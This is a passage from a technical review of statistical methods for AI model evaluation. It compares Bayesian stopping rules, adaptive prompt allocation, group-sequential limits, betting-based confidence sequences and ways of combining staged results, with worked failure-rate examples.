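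A second rule, the *stabilisation rule*, ends testing when the interval has almost stopped shrinking, even if it is still wider than the target. The software fits a straight line to recent interval widths and checks whether the slope is close to zero. This rule is a fallback for groups that would need an impractical number of tests to reach the target. It saves money, but the estimate may be less precise than the evaluator wanted.

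Both rules assume that the items in a group are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. If a benchmark starts with easy questions and optstop ends the group after 50 of them, the score will be too high. Shuffling prevents this, but the evaluation framework that runs optstop doesn't shuffle by default. Pilditch also warns that adaptive item selection, or a change in the tested model during the run, may invalidate the stopping decisions. An evaluator who switches to harder prompts after early successes therefore can't assume that optstop's precision claim still holds.

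Pilditch acknowledges that the principle doesn't strictly cover the item level, because optstop bases each item's prior partly on that item's own results. He argues that the prior's influence fades before testing on an item stops, and that the more important decisions use the group model, whose prior is fixed.

The default group prior may not suit safety evaluations. It puts about 95% of its probability on typical success rates between 5% and 95%, and only about 0.1% on rates below 1%. If the score is a failure rate, a developer may well expect it to be below 1%. Evaluators can change the prior, and optstop adds caution near zero.

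### What the nine-cell test can show

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each pairing one of three kinds of score with low, middling or high performance. The pass/fail settings used mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, on which the models scored about 5%, 50% and 83%. The other six used writing tasks, graded either on an 11-point scale or with continuous scores, and Pilditch varied performance by limiting the length of the answers. Each setting had 200 items, except one with 198, and ten attempts per item. Pilditch ran every attempt and recorded where optstop would have stopped.

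Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened run's average score differed from the full run's by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 in the worst cell. Pilditch also compared scores item by item and pooled the differences across cells. The pooled effect of stopping early was +0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to +0.003. At its default settings, the stabilisation rule would not have stopped any of the nine cells, so these results provide little evidence about that rule.

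The savings are impressive, and the test shows that many of the later attempts barely changed the average. But the test compares each shortened run with the full run that contains it, and the full run's average is also an estimate. In the earlier example of a model that always solves half of a large pool and never solves the other half, the average over even 200 items was typically 3.5 percentage points from the true value. A shortened run can closely match the full run and share an error that large.

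The item-by-item comparison also leaves out the items that optstop skipped. In one continuous cell, optstop stopped after one attempt on each of 54 items, so the comparison excludes the other 146. In the cell with the largest deviation, the two runs' averages differed by 0.022, but the mean difference on matched items was only 0.003. Most of that deviation therefore came from which items the shortened run included.

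Three cells, two of them with pass/fail scores, were undecided on their own because the intervals for their differences extended beyond the range Pilditch considered negligible. In the cell with a success rate of about 5%, the interval ran from −0.010 to +0.025, so stopping early could have lowered the score by 2.5 percentage points, half of the rate. Pooling made all nine cells acceptable, but it gives most weight to the cells with the most precise differences. By a rough calculation from the reported spreads, each of the undecided pass/fail cells contributes less than 1% of the pooled figure.

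Pooling could also hide a bias. For pass/fail scores, stopping when the interval is narrow also lets the observed variance set the number of tests, so it tends to push estimates of low rates down and high rates up. These biases can nearly cancel when averaged over cells with low and high rates.

A separate simulation did use known success rates, but with fixed sample sizes and no early stopping. Its nominal 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and to the indirect way the model estimates the average for the whole population of items.

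The simulation's settings suggest a more specific explanation. The interval describes the average success rate on the tested items, but the simulation checked it against the average for the population those items came from. With ten attempts per item and the variation simulated, differences between items and differences between attempts contribute equally to the error. An interval that accounts only for differences between attempts would cover the population average about 82% of the time, very close to the reported result. The interval may therefore be adequate for a score on the benchmark's own items but too narrow for claims about similar tasks outside the benchmark.

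### Choosing the next prompt by what it would teach

Stopping rules skip tests that no longer seem useful. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use the posterior to choose which prompt to run next. They estimate how many prompts in a fixed benchmark the system succeeds on more than, say, 90% of the time, which can be very different from the average score. In a single run of 27 questions from GAIA, a test of web-searching assistants, the agent answered 17 correctly. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a success rate above 90% was only six.

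Each prompt has its own success rate, with a separate prior. Let γ be the posterior probability that a prompt's rate is above the threshold. The variance of the number of prompts above the threshold is then the sum of γ × (1 − γ) over all prompts. A prompt that is equally likely to be above or below the threshold adds 0.25 to this sum, and one with a 99% chance of being above it adds about 0.01.

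The *greedy* rule calculates how much one more attempt at each prompt should reduce this sum, using the prompt's posterior mean as its success rate, and runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction. *Thompson sampling* makes the same calculation with success rates drawn at random from the posteriors, so it explores more. Kher and colleagues compared both rules with *round-robin*, which runs every prompt equally often. They stored many responses to each prompt and simulated 1,000 evaluations from them.

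On average, the greedy rule needed 43–44% fewer responses than round-robin on the two agent benchmarks, GAIA and ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. On MT-Bench, where a judge compares two models' answers, it needed less than half as many. It was also slightly more efficient than Thompson sampling. On JailbreakBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, neither rule had a significant advantage at a threshold of 95%, because the prompts barely differed. The model refused nearly all of them almost every time. At thresholds of 80% or below, the greedy rule needed 54–84% fewer responses.

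These savings measure how quickly each rule approaches the posterior based on *all* the stored responses. Kher and colleagues also measured the error against a simple count of the prompts whose observed success rate was above the threshold, which involves no prior. The table gives round-robin's average error divided by the greedy rule's, after ten responses per prompt:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Threshold | Measured against the full posterior | Measured against the simple count |
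|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | 75% | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 95% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| ALFWorld | 15 | 90% | 3.01 | 1.02 |
| GAIA | 27 | 90% | 3.40 | 1.11 |

The threefold advantage on the agent benchmarks nearly disappears when the comparison is with a simple count that doesn't use the prior. Kher and colleagues point out that this count is noisy because it uses only 20 responses per prompt. That is a fair defence, but the agent experiments then show that the method converges faster to the model's eventual answer, without establishing how close that answer is to the truth.

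When an evaluator compares two systems, giving each its own greedy allocation may test them on very different mixes of prompts. Kher and colleagues propose choosing the prompt that is most informative about the difference and running both systems on it. In a simulation with an average of half a response per prompt for each system, this joint rule identified the better system in 84% of runs, compared with about 73% for round-robin. Separate greedy allocations reached 92%, but gave both systems the same tests in only 6% of runs. Unequal testing does no harm if the statistical model is right, but equal testing protects the comparison if the model is wrong, although it is less efficient.

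### Whether the prior carries the estimate

An adaptive rule can leave some prompts untested at first. Until those prompts are tested, their share of the estimate comes from the prior alone. Kher and colleagues found that with a budget averaging one response per prompt, the greedy rule had tried all the prompts on MT-Bench, about two thirds on the agent benchmarks and 26% on JailbreakBench. It had tried all the JailbreakBench prompts once the budget reached an average of four responses per prompt.

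The prior still matters even when every prompt is tested once or twice. Kher and colleagues repeated the analysis with five priors, ranging from a uniform one to one under which prompts succeed almost always or almost never. On JailbreakBench, with five responses per prompt, the average error in the count varied across priors by about 60 prompts out of 100 under round-robin and by 70 under the greedy rule.

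The arithmetic for one prompt shows why. If the model refuses a harmful request five times out of five, the uniform prior gives a 26% probability that its refusal rate is above 95%, while the most extreme of the five priors gives 89%. Both are defensible, since five tests can hardly distinguish a refusal rate of 90% from one of 99%. Across 95 such prompts, an evaluator using the uniform prior would expect 25 to have refusal rates above 95%, and one using the most extreme prior would expect 85. Neither allocation rule can resolve this difference without more tests.

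On the other three benchmarks, the spread between priors was much smaller, and by five responses per prompt it was smaller under the greedy rule than under round-robin. The check supports Kher and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive allocation doesn't systematically increase dependence on the prior. But the prior matters most on their safety benchmark, which has a strict threshold and rare failures.

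A wrong model of the scores can do more damage than a wrong prior. In another experiment, two language models judged the helpfulness of 100 answers on a five-point scale. Kher and colleagues simulated the scores from the judges' probabilities, so they knew the correct count. With a flexible model that assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, the adaptive rules needed 81–88% less budget than round-robin, and their 90% intervals contained the true value in 98–100% of runs.

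They then tried a model that assumes each answer's scores cluster around a single level. This model can't represent one judge's scores, because that judge often gave the same answer both very high and very low scores. Adaptive allocation sent most of the tests to those answers because they looked the most uncertain. The extra data narrowed the 90% intervals without correcting the model, and the intervals contained the true value in only 13–23% of runs.

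### Calibration on average and at a fixed rate

A Bayesian who reports a 95% probability many times should be right about 95% of the time. This property, called *calibration*, holds under any stopping rule if the true rates follow the prior. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) states this result formally, on the condition that the prior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, and adds that the result has limited practical value when evaluators use a convenient prior they don't fully believe.

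Rosenbaum and Rubin (1984), in *Sensitivity of Bayes Inference with Data-Dependent Stopping Rules*, argue that a wrong prior has worse consequences when the decision to stop depends on the results. In their example, an analyst uses a flat prior although the true values follow a normal distribution. The actual coverage of the 95% intervals is further from 95% with data-dependent stopping than without it.

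The same thing can happen in a safety evaluation. Suppose an evaluator with a uniform prior clears a hazard category as soon as the posterior gives a 95% probability that its failure rate is below 10%. They check after every prompt, so they can clear the category after 28 prompts with no failures, 45 with one, 60 with two, 75 with three or 88 with four. If they haven't cleared it after 88, they give up. Another evaluator uses the same prior and standard but always runs 88 prompts and checks once at the end.

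| | Check after every test | Check once, after 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clearing a category that fails 5% of the time | 65% | 55% |
| Chance of clearing one that fails 10% of the time | 12.4% | 5.3% |
| Chance of clearing one that fails 12% of the time | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Wrong clearances, if half of all categories fail at 5% and half at 12% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

If true failure rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as the prior assumes, just under 5% of the clearances would be wrong even with constant checking. But if half of the categories fail 5% of the time and the other half 12%, 8% of the clearances would be wrong. Under the uniform prior, most unsafe categories have failure rates far above 10%, which would soon become obvious, so the model underestimates how often a category just above the limit will have a lucky run. Checking only once gives fewer chances to stop during a lucky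 run.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, demonstrate this with simulations of hypothesis tests. They first repeat an experiment by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, which draws the true effect from the prior, generates data, and stops when the odds for either hypothesis reach 10 to 1 or the sample reaches 25. The reported odds are correct: among runs that report odds of 3.5 to 1, the favoured hypothesis is true 3.5 times as often as the other.

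They then run a similar test in which the true effect always has the same plausible size. The reported odds are slightly off with a fixed sample, but with optional stopping they are considerably too high on average in runs that stop early. Other effect sizes produce similar results.

Some standard priors create a further difficulty because they depend on the stopping rule. With two failures in 20 prompts, Jeffreys' prior, a common choice for pass/fail data, gives a posterior mean failure rate of 11.9% if the evaluator planned 20 tests and 9.8% if they planned to stop at the second failure. The stopping rule principle doesn't apply here because it assumes the same prior in both cases. Kher and colleagues use the fixed-sample version throughout their adaptive experiments. This is consistent, but the prior then loses its usual justification as the neutral choice for the design.

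Bayesians reply that evaluators never know the true failure rate, so a method's performance at one fixed rate isn't relevant to them. Evaluators should choose a prior they believe and then trust the posterior. On this view, the mistake in the earlier example was using a uniform prior. An evaluator who knew that half of the categories fail 5% of the time and the rest 12% would be only 89% sure, after 28 clean prompts, that a category was in the 5% group. If they waited until they were 95% sure, which would take 39 clean prompts, their error rate would stay below 5% however often they checked the results.

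de Heide and Grünwald largely accept this for someone whose prior expresses real beliefs, to the point of being willing to bet on it. Most people choose priors partly for convenience, and they would be reluctant to make those bets. Evaluators can narrow the gap by estimating the prior from earlier models or from many similar categories. This works less well for a new model whose failures may differ from those of its predecessors, and a developer's own beliefs about its product are a poor basis for reassuring anyone else.

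### What simulation against known truth would settle

Much of this dispute is about how large the errors are, which simulation can measure. An evaluator can set the true failure rates, generate results, run the complete procedure with its allocation and stopping rules, and record the bias, mean squared error and coverage at each rate. The evaluator would then compare these with the same measures for a fixed plan that uses the same effort on average. The simulated failure rates should include some that are very low and some just above the safety limit, and some runs should deliberately use a wrong prior or a wrong model of how items differ.

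Two studies have each done part of this check. Pilditch measured coverage without early stopping, but his tests of stopping on synthetic data had too few repetitions to measure coverage. Kher and colleagues measured coverage under adaptive allocation for their two judges. With 1,000 repetitions at each setting, a coverage estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious shortfall. Simulated results cost far less than real agent runs, so there is little reason to skip this check before using an adaptive rule for a release decision.

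Simulation can't show that the chosen failure rates resemble those of the next model. Evaluators also have to decide whether a 95% claim should hold on average over a believable prior or at every possible failure rate, and simulation can't settle that. The average may be enough for a company choosing where to look for faults, but a regulator who doesn't share the company's prior has reason to ask for a guarantee at every failure rate, which requires intervals designed for continuous monitoring.

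## Watch continuously and accept wider intervals

Some statisticians use intervals whose guarantee holds at every failure rate without any prior. These intervals are wider than the textbook ones, but the evaluator can watch the results come in and decide when to stop based on them. With the right construction, the evaluator can also move tests between categories along the way.

The textbook 95% interval doesn't allow this. Suppose a model fails on exactly 10% of requests and an evaluator wants to know whether its rate differs from 10%. With one look at the end, the interval wrongly excludes 10% in about 5% of runs. An evaluator who looks five times and stops as soon as the interval excludes 10% has five chances to make the same mistake. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm when the looks are equally spaced and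 the outcomes are normally distributed:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Checking an ordinary interval indefinitely as results come in is certain to produce a false alarm eventually. Hait simulated repeated checks on two equally good AI systems, stopping whenever an ordinary interval put a particular one ahead. This happened in 16.38% of runs, compared with 2.5% for a single planned check.

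Pocock was worried about common practice in medicine. In his survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of the investigators had analysed interim results, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

### Planned looks with stricter limits

A *group-sequential* design uses the ordinary test with a stricter threshold at each look. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time. With five looks, a result must be significant at the 1.58% level instead of 5%, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The interval extends 2.41 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, so it is 23% wider. Pocock gives the example of a lymphoma trial in which the final difference between two drug combinations was significant at the 5% level but not at 1.58%, and he called it "interesting but inconclusive".

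O'Brien and Fleming proposed limits that start very strict and relax as the data accumulate. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, their limit on the standardized result falls in proportion to one over the square root of the information collected. A kidney trial described in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* planned three looks on this pattern, at significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. Pocock's design would have used 2.21% at each look. Because the last level is so close to 5%, the trial needed only 14 more patients, 560 instead of 546, but it could stop at the first look only if the results were extreme.

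In both versions, the evaluator must choose the number of looks before the run, and an unplanned sixth look breaks the guarantee. For medical trials, the reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks for an explanation of interim analyses and stopping guidelines. An evaluation report could easily include the same.

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's limits to evaluations of AI models that read both images and text. They replayed stored results for 206 models, adding examples in batches. Stopping when the margin of error reached ±2.5 percentage points used 80% fewer examples than the full benchmark of about 14,400. Most of that saving comes from accepting a wider margin than the full benchmark's, which is about ±1.35 points. A fixed plan with a fifth of the examples would have done at least as well, but the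 evaluator would have had to know beforehand that a fifth was enough.

Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. However, the sequential method could use up to twelve times as many examples, because it could continue to the end of the benchmark. They acknowledge in a footnote that their fixed-size analysis has more statistical power per example. The sequential method usually saved at least 60% of the examples when the gap between models was more than 2 points, but it typically used them all when the gap was below 1.2 points.

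Pocock's calculation assumes that each batch contains independent results from the same mix of strata. An evaluator who shifts testing effort between strata after each look at the results needs a more general method.

### A bet that rarely pays if the claim is true

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value, no matter how often evaluators check the results or when they stop. Statisticians build it from a betting game. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) describes the evidence against a claim as the wealth of a gambler who keeps betting against it.

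Suppose an evaluator hopes to show that a model's failure rate is below 10%. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the rate is 10% or more. Before each test, the gambler stakes a share *c* of their money on a pass, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 10%. Let X be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and let v be the claimed rate of 10%. Each test then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

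1 − c + c × (1 − X) / (1 − v)

If the gambler stakes half, a pass multiplies their wealth by 0.5 + 0.5 / 0.9 = 1.056, and a failure multiplies it by 0.5. At a true failure rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the game is fair. At a higher rate, the gambler loses on average. *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021) gives this formula for any score with a known maximum and allows *c* to depend on anything known before the test.

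*Ville's inequality*, from 1939, implies that a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Suppose every gambler quits on reaching $20. Their average wealth cannot grow beyond $1 because the game is fair, but if more than 5% of them reached $20, their money alone would bring the average above $1. An evaluator who checks after every test and rejects the claim when the wealth reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it if it is true.

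In this game, the evaluator can clear the model after 56 prompts with no failures, 70 with one or 84 with two. The Bayesian evaluator with a uniform prior needed half as many clean prompts, but 12.4% of the time they wrongly cleared a category with a 10% failure rate. The betting evaluator's error rate stays below 5% however long they keep testing. If they stake everything on each prompt, they can reach $20 after 29 clean prompts, but a single failure leaves them with nothing.

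To turn the game into an interval, the evaluator plays a separate game for every candidate failure rate from 0% to 100%. They put half of each dollar on the true rate being lower than the candidate and half on its being higher. The interval contains every candidate whose balance has never reached $20. The game for the true rate is fair, so its balance reaches $20 in at most 5% of runs. In all other runs, every interval computed along the way contains the true rate.

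A running measure of evidence of this kind is called an *e-process*. It starts at 1, never goes below zero, and, if the claim is true, averages at most 1 at any stopping time.

### Moving tests without spoiling the game

The evaluator can use all the results so far to set the probability of testing each stratum next, provided they make the draw before seeing the outcome. In the same way, a fair game stays fair when a gambler uses past results to choose each bet, as long as they bet before seeing the next result.

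Hait's *pooled design* uses this to cover the whole evaluation with one confidence sequence. If stratum j has weight q_j in the estimand and probability π_j of being drawn next, the evaluator multiplies a result from that stratum by q_j / π_j, as in inverse-probability weighting. The probabilities cancel as before, so the expected value of the next reweighted result, given everything so far, is always the estimand.

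In the example of office and security requests, suppose the evaluator starts by drawing each kind half the time. A security failure then counts as 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and an office failure as 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The expected result is 0.5 × 20% × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1% × 1.8 = 2.9%. If the evaluator responds to early failures by drawing security requests 70% of the time, a security failure counts as about 0.14 and an office failure as 3. The expected result is still 2.9%, so the evaluator can keep betting in the same game after the change.

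Recording office failures as a larger value can widen the interval, because many confidence sequences for bounded scores get wider as the largest possible value grows. Hait points to newer betting methods that need no known maximum. Drawing the strata in their target proportions also avoids the problem, because the results then need no reweighting.

As with LURE, every stratum with weight in the estimand must keep some chance of selection. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes an audit of labels in 300 strata, defined by label and camera station. The audit allocates 40% of the selection probability as simple random sampling would. Another 30% favors strata where the results vary most, and the remaining 30% follows a rule that limits how large the weights can become. The audit can therefore concentrate on uncertain labels without dropping a stratum because of a few lucky early results.

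### One interval for the total or one for each stratum

An evaluator can instead keep a separate confidence sequence for each stratum, multiply each margin of error by the stratum's weight, and add the results. The calculation for this *stratified design* doesn't use selection probabilities, but the combined estimate is much less precise.

Hait calculates the difference for J strata with equal weight, cost and spread. After N tests, each stratum has had N / J tests, so its margin is √J times as wide as it would be with N tests. The weighted sum of the J margins has the same width as each one. All J intervals must also hold at once, so each has to use an error level of 5% / J, which widens them further. With four strata, the total interval is therefore at least twice as wide as the pooled one and needs at least four times as many tests to reach the same width. The pooled interval is narrower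 because errors in different strata partly cancel in an average, whereas adding up the margins allows for all the errors going in the same direction.

In a simulation with four unequal strata, Hait counted the tests needed to show that one system was better than another, running both systems on every test. The stratified design needed a median of 4,520 at best. The pooled design needed 965 when it drew the strata in their target proportions, and 765 when it favoured the strata that contributed most to the variance. Hait checked the results of the two designs at different intervals, but this made little difference.

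Hait then replayed stored answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with its 57 subjects as strata. Showing that Llama-3-70B-Instruct was better than Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct when every subject counted equally took a median of 305 tests with the pooled design and 30,385 with the stratified design. The choice of design mattered far more than the allocation rule, which changed the stratified design's number by at most 28%.

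Separate intervals require extra tests, but they let an evaluator tell the developer which hazard categories are worst, with a guarantee for each. If a regulator later decides that security requests should count for half of the total, the evaluator can recompute the overall interval from the same data. A pooled sequence is valid only for the weights chosen before the run.

An evaluator who can list the plausible weightings in advance can use fewer tests. Hait used one stream of tests for three weightings of the MMLU subjects. Showing that Llama was ahead under all three took a median of 285 tests, compared with about 200 for one weighting. Reporting a separate interval for each of the three took 445.

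The stratified design also changes the best way to divide the tests. If tests cost the same in every stratum, the ideal number of tests in a stratum is proportional to (q_j × σ_j)^(2/3), where σ_j is the standard deviation of its scores. A stratum whose q_j × σ_j is eight times as large as another's should therefore get four times as many tests, while Neyman allocation would give it eight times as many. The evaluator can estimate the standard deviations during the run without losing the guarantee.

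For a single total, there are sharper ways to use stratified data. In *Sequential stratified inference for the mean*, Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024) use the fact that many combinations of stratum rates give the same total. For example, two equal strata with an overall rate of 10% could have rates of 10% and 10%, or 5% and 15%. For each combination, a gambler bets in both strata, and the evaluator multiplies the two amounts of wealth. The evaluator rejects the overall claim once this product is at least $20 for every combination. Having $4 in one stratum and $5 in the other meets the threshold for one combination, although neither amount would be convincing on its own.

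Spertus and colleagues allow optional stopping in each stratum and apply their tests to election audits. Hait says that adding up separate intervals is deliberately conservative when only the total matters, and did not run the Spertus method on the MMLU data. The hundredfold difference therefore comes from requiring 57 separate guarantees in one particular construction, and doesn't show that stratified sampling has to be that inefficient.

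### Surrogate predictions with a continuous guarantee

*CELEUS* (2026) combines a confidence sequence with surrogate predictions and adaptive selection, two ideas from active testing. It addresses the case where an evaluator has a large fixed pool of items and wants to stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

1. Before the run, a cheap surrogate supplies a predicted score for every item.
2. In each round, the evaluator assigns probabilities to the untested items, favouring those on which the surrogate is likely to be wrong. No item's probability goes below 40% of what a uniform draw would give it.
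3. The evaluator draws one item, obtains its true score, and estimates the pool average from the known scores and the surrogate's predictions for the rest.
4. The evaluator corrects this estimate with the surrogate's error on the new item, divided by the item's selection probability and the pool size.
5. The corrected estimate is unbiased given the past, so it can serve as the next result in the betting game.

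The experiments used pools of between 68,221 and 127,600 items from two text-classification tasks and MMLU. Surrogates with 7 or 8 billion parameters helped evaluate much larger models, such as Llama-3-70B. The target was a 95% interval with a total width of 5 percentage points. These are the median numbers of labels needed:

| Method | SST-2 | MMLU | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard e-process, uniform sampling | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
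| CELEUS without surrogate or adaptive selection | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| Full CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

Full CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard e-process. Much of that saving comes from how it builds the interval, as the middle row shows. The surrogate and adaptive selection together saved a further 18% on SST-2, 37% on MMLU and 30% on AG News.

The table does not include a fixed plan. For pass/fail scores, an evaluator who looks only once can get an ordinary interval of the same width from a random sample of at most 1,537 items. Even Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a cautious guarantee without assuming normality, needs only 2,951 items. On these benchmarks, continuous monitoring therefore required more additional labels than the surrogate and adaptive selection saved.

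Like some earlier versions of active testing, CELEUS reduces the number of labels needed, but not the number of model runs, because its selection rules use the tested model's answers to every item in the pool.

A separate test on synthetic data shows why the guarantee matters. *CELEUS* compares its method with Cer-Eval, an earlier method that uses the same results to learn how to divide the pool and to compute the interval. When Cer-Eval stopped, its 95% interval missed the true value in 16.1% of runs, while the CELEUS interval missed it in 2.1%. The setting was chosen to expose this weakness, so 16.1% is not a typical error rate for Cer-Eval. The 2.1% is well below the permitted 5%, which suggests the CELEUS intervals were wider than necessary.

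### The interval is protected, but the estimate is not

The guarantee doesn't cover the failure rate that the evaluator reports on stopping. In the game against a 10% failure rate, the extra tests mainly pull down the observed rate in unlucky runs, as in the ten-prompt example. If the evaluator continues until they clear the model, the observed rate averages about 4.0% when the true rate is 5% and about 1.6% when it is 2%, which is about a fifth too low in both cases.

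The observed failure rate at clearance is always below 7.3%, because the gambler cannot reach $20 with a higher one. This is true even in the rare runs that wrongly clear a model with a true failure rate of 10%. A developer who quotes only the observed rate leaves out the conclusion that the method's error guarantee covers, which is that the true rate is below 10%.

LURE's weights don't solve this, and *CELEUS* warns that its own estimate, which uses similar weights, doesn't either. The evaluator should report the interval first and say which rule ended the run.

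The sequence also can't correct for choices made before it starts. If a team tries several scoring rules on the same data and monitors the one that looks best, the interval doesn't account for that search. Hait recommends a held-out confirmatory stage in such cases.

### What it costs and when it pays

How the price compares with a fixed plan depends mostly on how far the true rate is from the threshold. Suppose an evaluator who wants to rule out a failure rate of 10% expects the true rate to be about 5%. A fixed plan of 240 tests that clears the model if at most 16 fail has about a 90% chance of success at that rate, and at most a 5% chance of clearing a model that fails 10% of the time. The table compares it with the betting game above, with no limit on the number of tests:

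| True failure rate | Chance that the fixed plan of 240 clears the model | Average tests until the betting game clears it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Nearly 100% | 77 |
| 5% | About 90% | 181 |
| 7% | About 48% | About 1,700 |

If the model is much safer than expected, betting saves two thirds of the tests. At a true rate of 5%, it still saves a quarter on average, but some runs go on far beyond 240 tests. If betting is also capped at 240 tests, it clears the model in just under 80% of runs, compared with 90% for the fixed plan. At 7%, this stake is too aggressive and the game takes very long. A smaller stake would work better there, but would take longer to clear a very safe model. If the true rate is 10% or more, the game will probably never end, so the evaluator also needs a limit on the number of tests or a second game that can show the model is unsafe.

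Intervals that must also handle unknown variances and several strata can require more tests. In Hait's four-stratum simulation, a fixed one-sided test would need about 403 tests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 558 for a 90% chance. The pooled sequence needed a median of 965. Hait warns that these figures come with different guarantees. The fixed calculation also assumes that the evaluator already knows the variances and roughly how large the difference is, which few evaluators know for a new model.

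Better methods may eliminate some of the extra tests. For the comparison of Llama and Mixtral with equally weighted subjects, Hait calculates that any method that has the same one-sided 5% guarantee and always reaches the right answer needs at least 117 tests on average. The pooled sequence averaged 227, more than the roughly 165 that a fixed plan with a 90% chance of success would need by Hait's variance figures. A sequence close to the theoretical minimum would need fewer tests on average than the fixed plan.

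Continuous monitoring suits an evaluator who faces a yes-or-no decision, has expensive tests and doesn't know whether the answer will be obvious. It works well for screening many models or hazard categories, because most will be far from the threshold and the tests saved on them can be used on the few that are close. If an evaluator needs a precise estimate and will spend the whole budget anyway, continuous monitoring widens the interval for little benefit. If they only want a chance to stop after a disastrous first batch, two or three planned looks with O'Brien–Fleming limits widen the interval much less.

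## How results from several stages should be combined

Methods for continuous monitoring keep the confidence interval valid, but the evaluator still has to report a single failure rate. A staged run produces one rate for each stage, and often one for each stratum within a stage. The weights used to average these rates determine whether the combined rate is biased and how much it varies.

### When each rule is unbiased

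The pooled mean weights each stage by its number of tests, so it is unbiased if those numbers don't depend on the results.

Evaluators can also fix the stage weights before the run, for example at one half each. The combined rate is then a × Y₁ + (1 − a) × Y₂, where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two stages' failure rates and a is the first stage's weight. As the covariance formula implies, this estimate is unbiased even if the first stage's results determine the size of the second. The second stage must contain at least one test, so an evaluator who drops a category after seeing no failures in the first stage can't use this rule.

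Researchers who combine published studies usually weight each result by the inverse of its estimated variance. If every test has the same variance, this gives the pooled mean and its bias. If the evaluator estimates the variance separately for each stage, the combined rate is unbiased when the stage sizes don't depend on the results and the scores are normally distributed, which pass/fail scores are not.

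With several strata, stratum means weighted to the target mix give an unbiased total if every stratum's own mean is unbiased.

Probability-weighted estimates are unbiased if every item had some chance of selection and the evaluator fixed the total number of draws in advance. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, attribute the difference between these estimates and the pooled mean to the denominator. The probability-weighted estimate divides by the total number of draws, which is constant, while the pooled mean for one category divides by the number of draws that category received, which is random and depends on its early results.

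### The ten-prompt example with other weights

In the ten-prompt example, the model fails on 5% of prompts. The evaluator runs ten prompts, then 30 more if the model failed on any of them or 5 more if it failed on none, for an average of 25 prompts per run. The pooled mean averages 3.75% across runs, while weighting the two stage means equally gives an average of 5%, the true rate.

Their accuracy is easiest to compare in squared percentage points. One pass/fail test has a variance of 5 × 95 = 475, so a fixed run of 25 prompts has a variance of 475 / 25 = 19 and a typical error of √19 ≈ 4.4 percentage points.

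The first stage has a variance of 475 / 10 = 47.5. The second has a variance of 475 / 5 = 95 after a clean start and 475 / 30 = 15.8 after a failure. Clean starts occur in 59.9% of runs, so the second stage's variance averages 0.599 × 95 + 0.401 × 15.8 = 63.2. The errors of the two stages are uncorrelated, so weighting the stages equally gives a mean squared error of (47.5 + 63.2) / 4 = 27.7, or a typical error of 5.3 points.

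The error of the pooled mean must be calculated separately for each kind of start. After a clean start, the pooled mean averages 1.67%, which is 3.33 points too low, with a standard deviation of 3.25 points, so its mean squared error is 3.33² + 3.25² = 21.7. After a failure, it averages 6.87%, which is 1.87 points too high, with a standard deviation of 3.24 points, so its mean squared error is 14.0. Weighting the two errors by how often each kind of start occurs gives an overall mean squared error of 18.6, and its square root gives a typical error of 4.3 points.

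Equal weights are less accurate because they give a tiny second stage too much influence. If the first stage has no failures, a single failure in a five-prompt second stage raises the combined rate from 0% to 10%. Even the best fixed weights for this example, 57% and 43%, reduce the typical error only to 5.2 points.

Probability weights do even worse. Suppose the evaluator plans a second stage of 30 prompts but, after seeing no failures in the first stage, runs only five of them, chosen at random. Each prompt had a one in six chance of being run, so each result counts six times. This is equivalent to fixed weights of one quarter on the first stage and three quarters on the second. If one of the five results is a failure, the evaluator reports a failure rate of 15%. The typical error is 6.2 points.

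| How the evaluator combines the results | Average report | Typical error, in points | Runs that report 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | 3.75% | 4.3 | 46% |
| Equal stage weights | 5.00% | 5.3 | 46% |
| Probability weights | 5.00% | 6.2 | 46% |
| Second stage only | 5.00% | 8.0 | 55% |
| Estimated precision | 2.2% | 4.6 | 68% |
| Fixed run of 25 prompts | 5.00% | 4.4 | 28% |
| Reporting 0% without testing | 0% | 5.0 | 100% |

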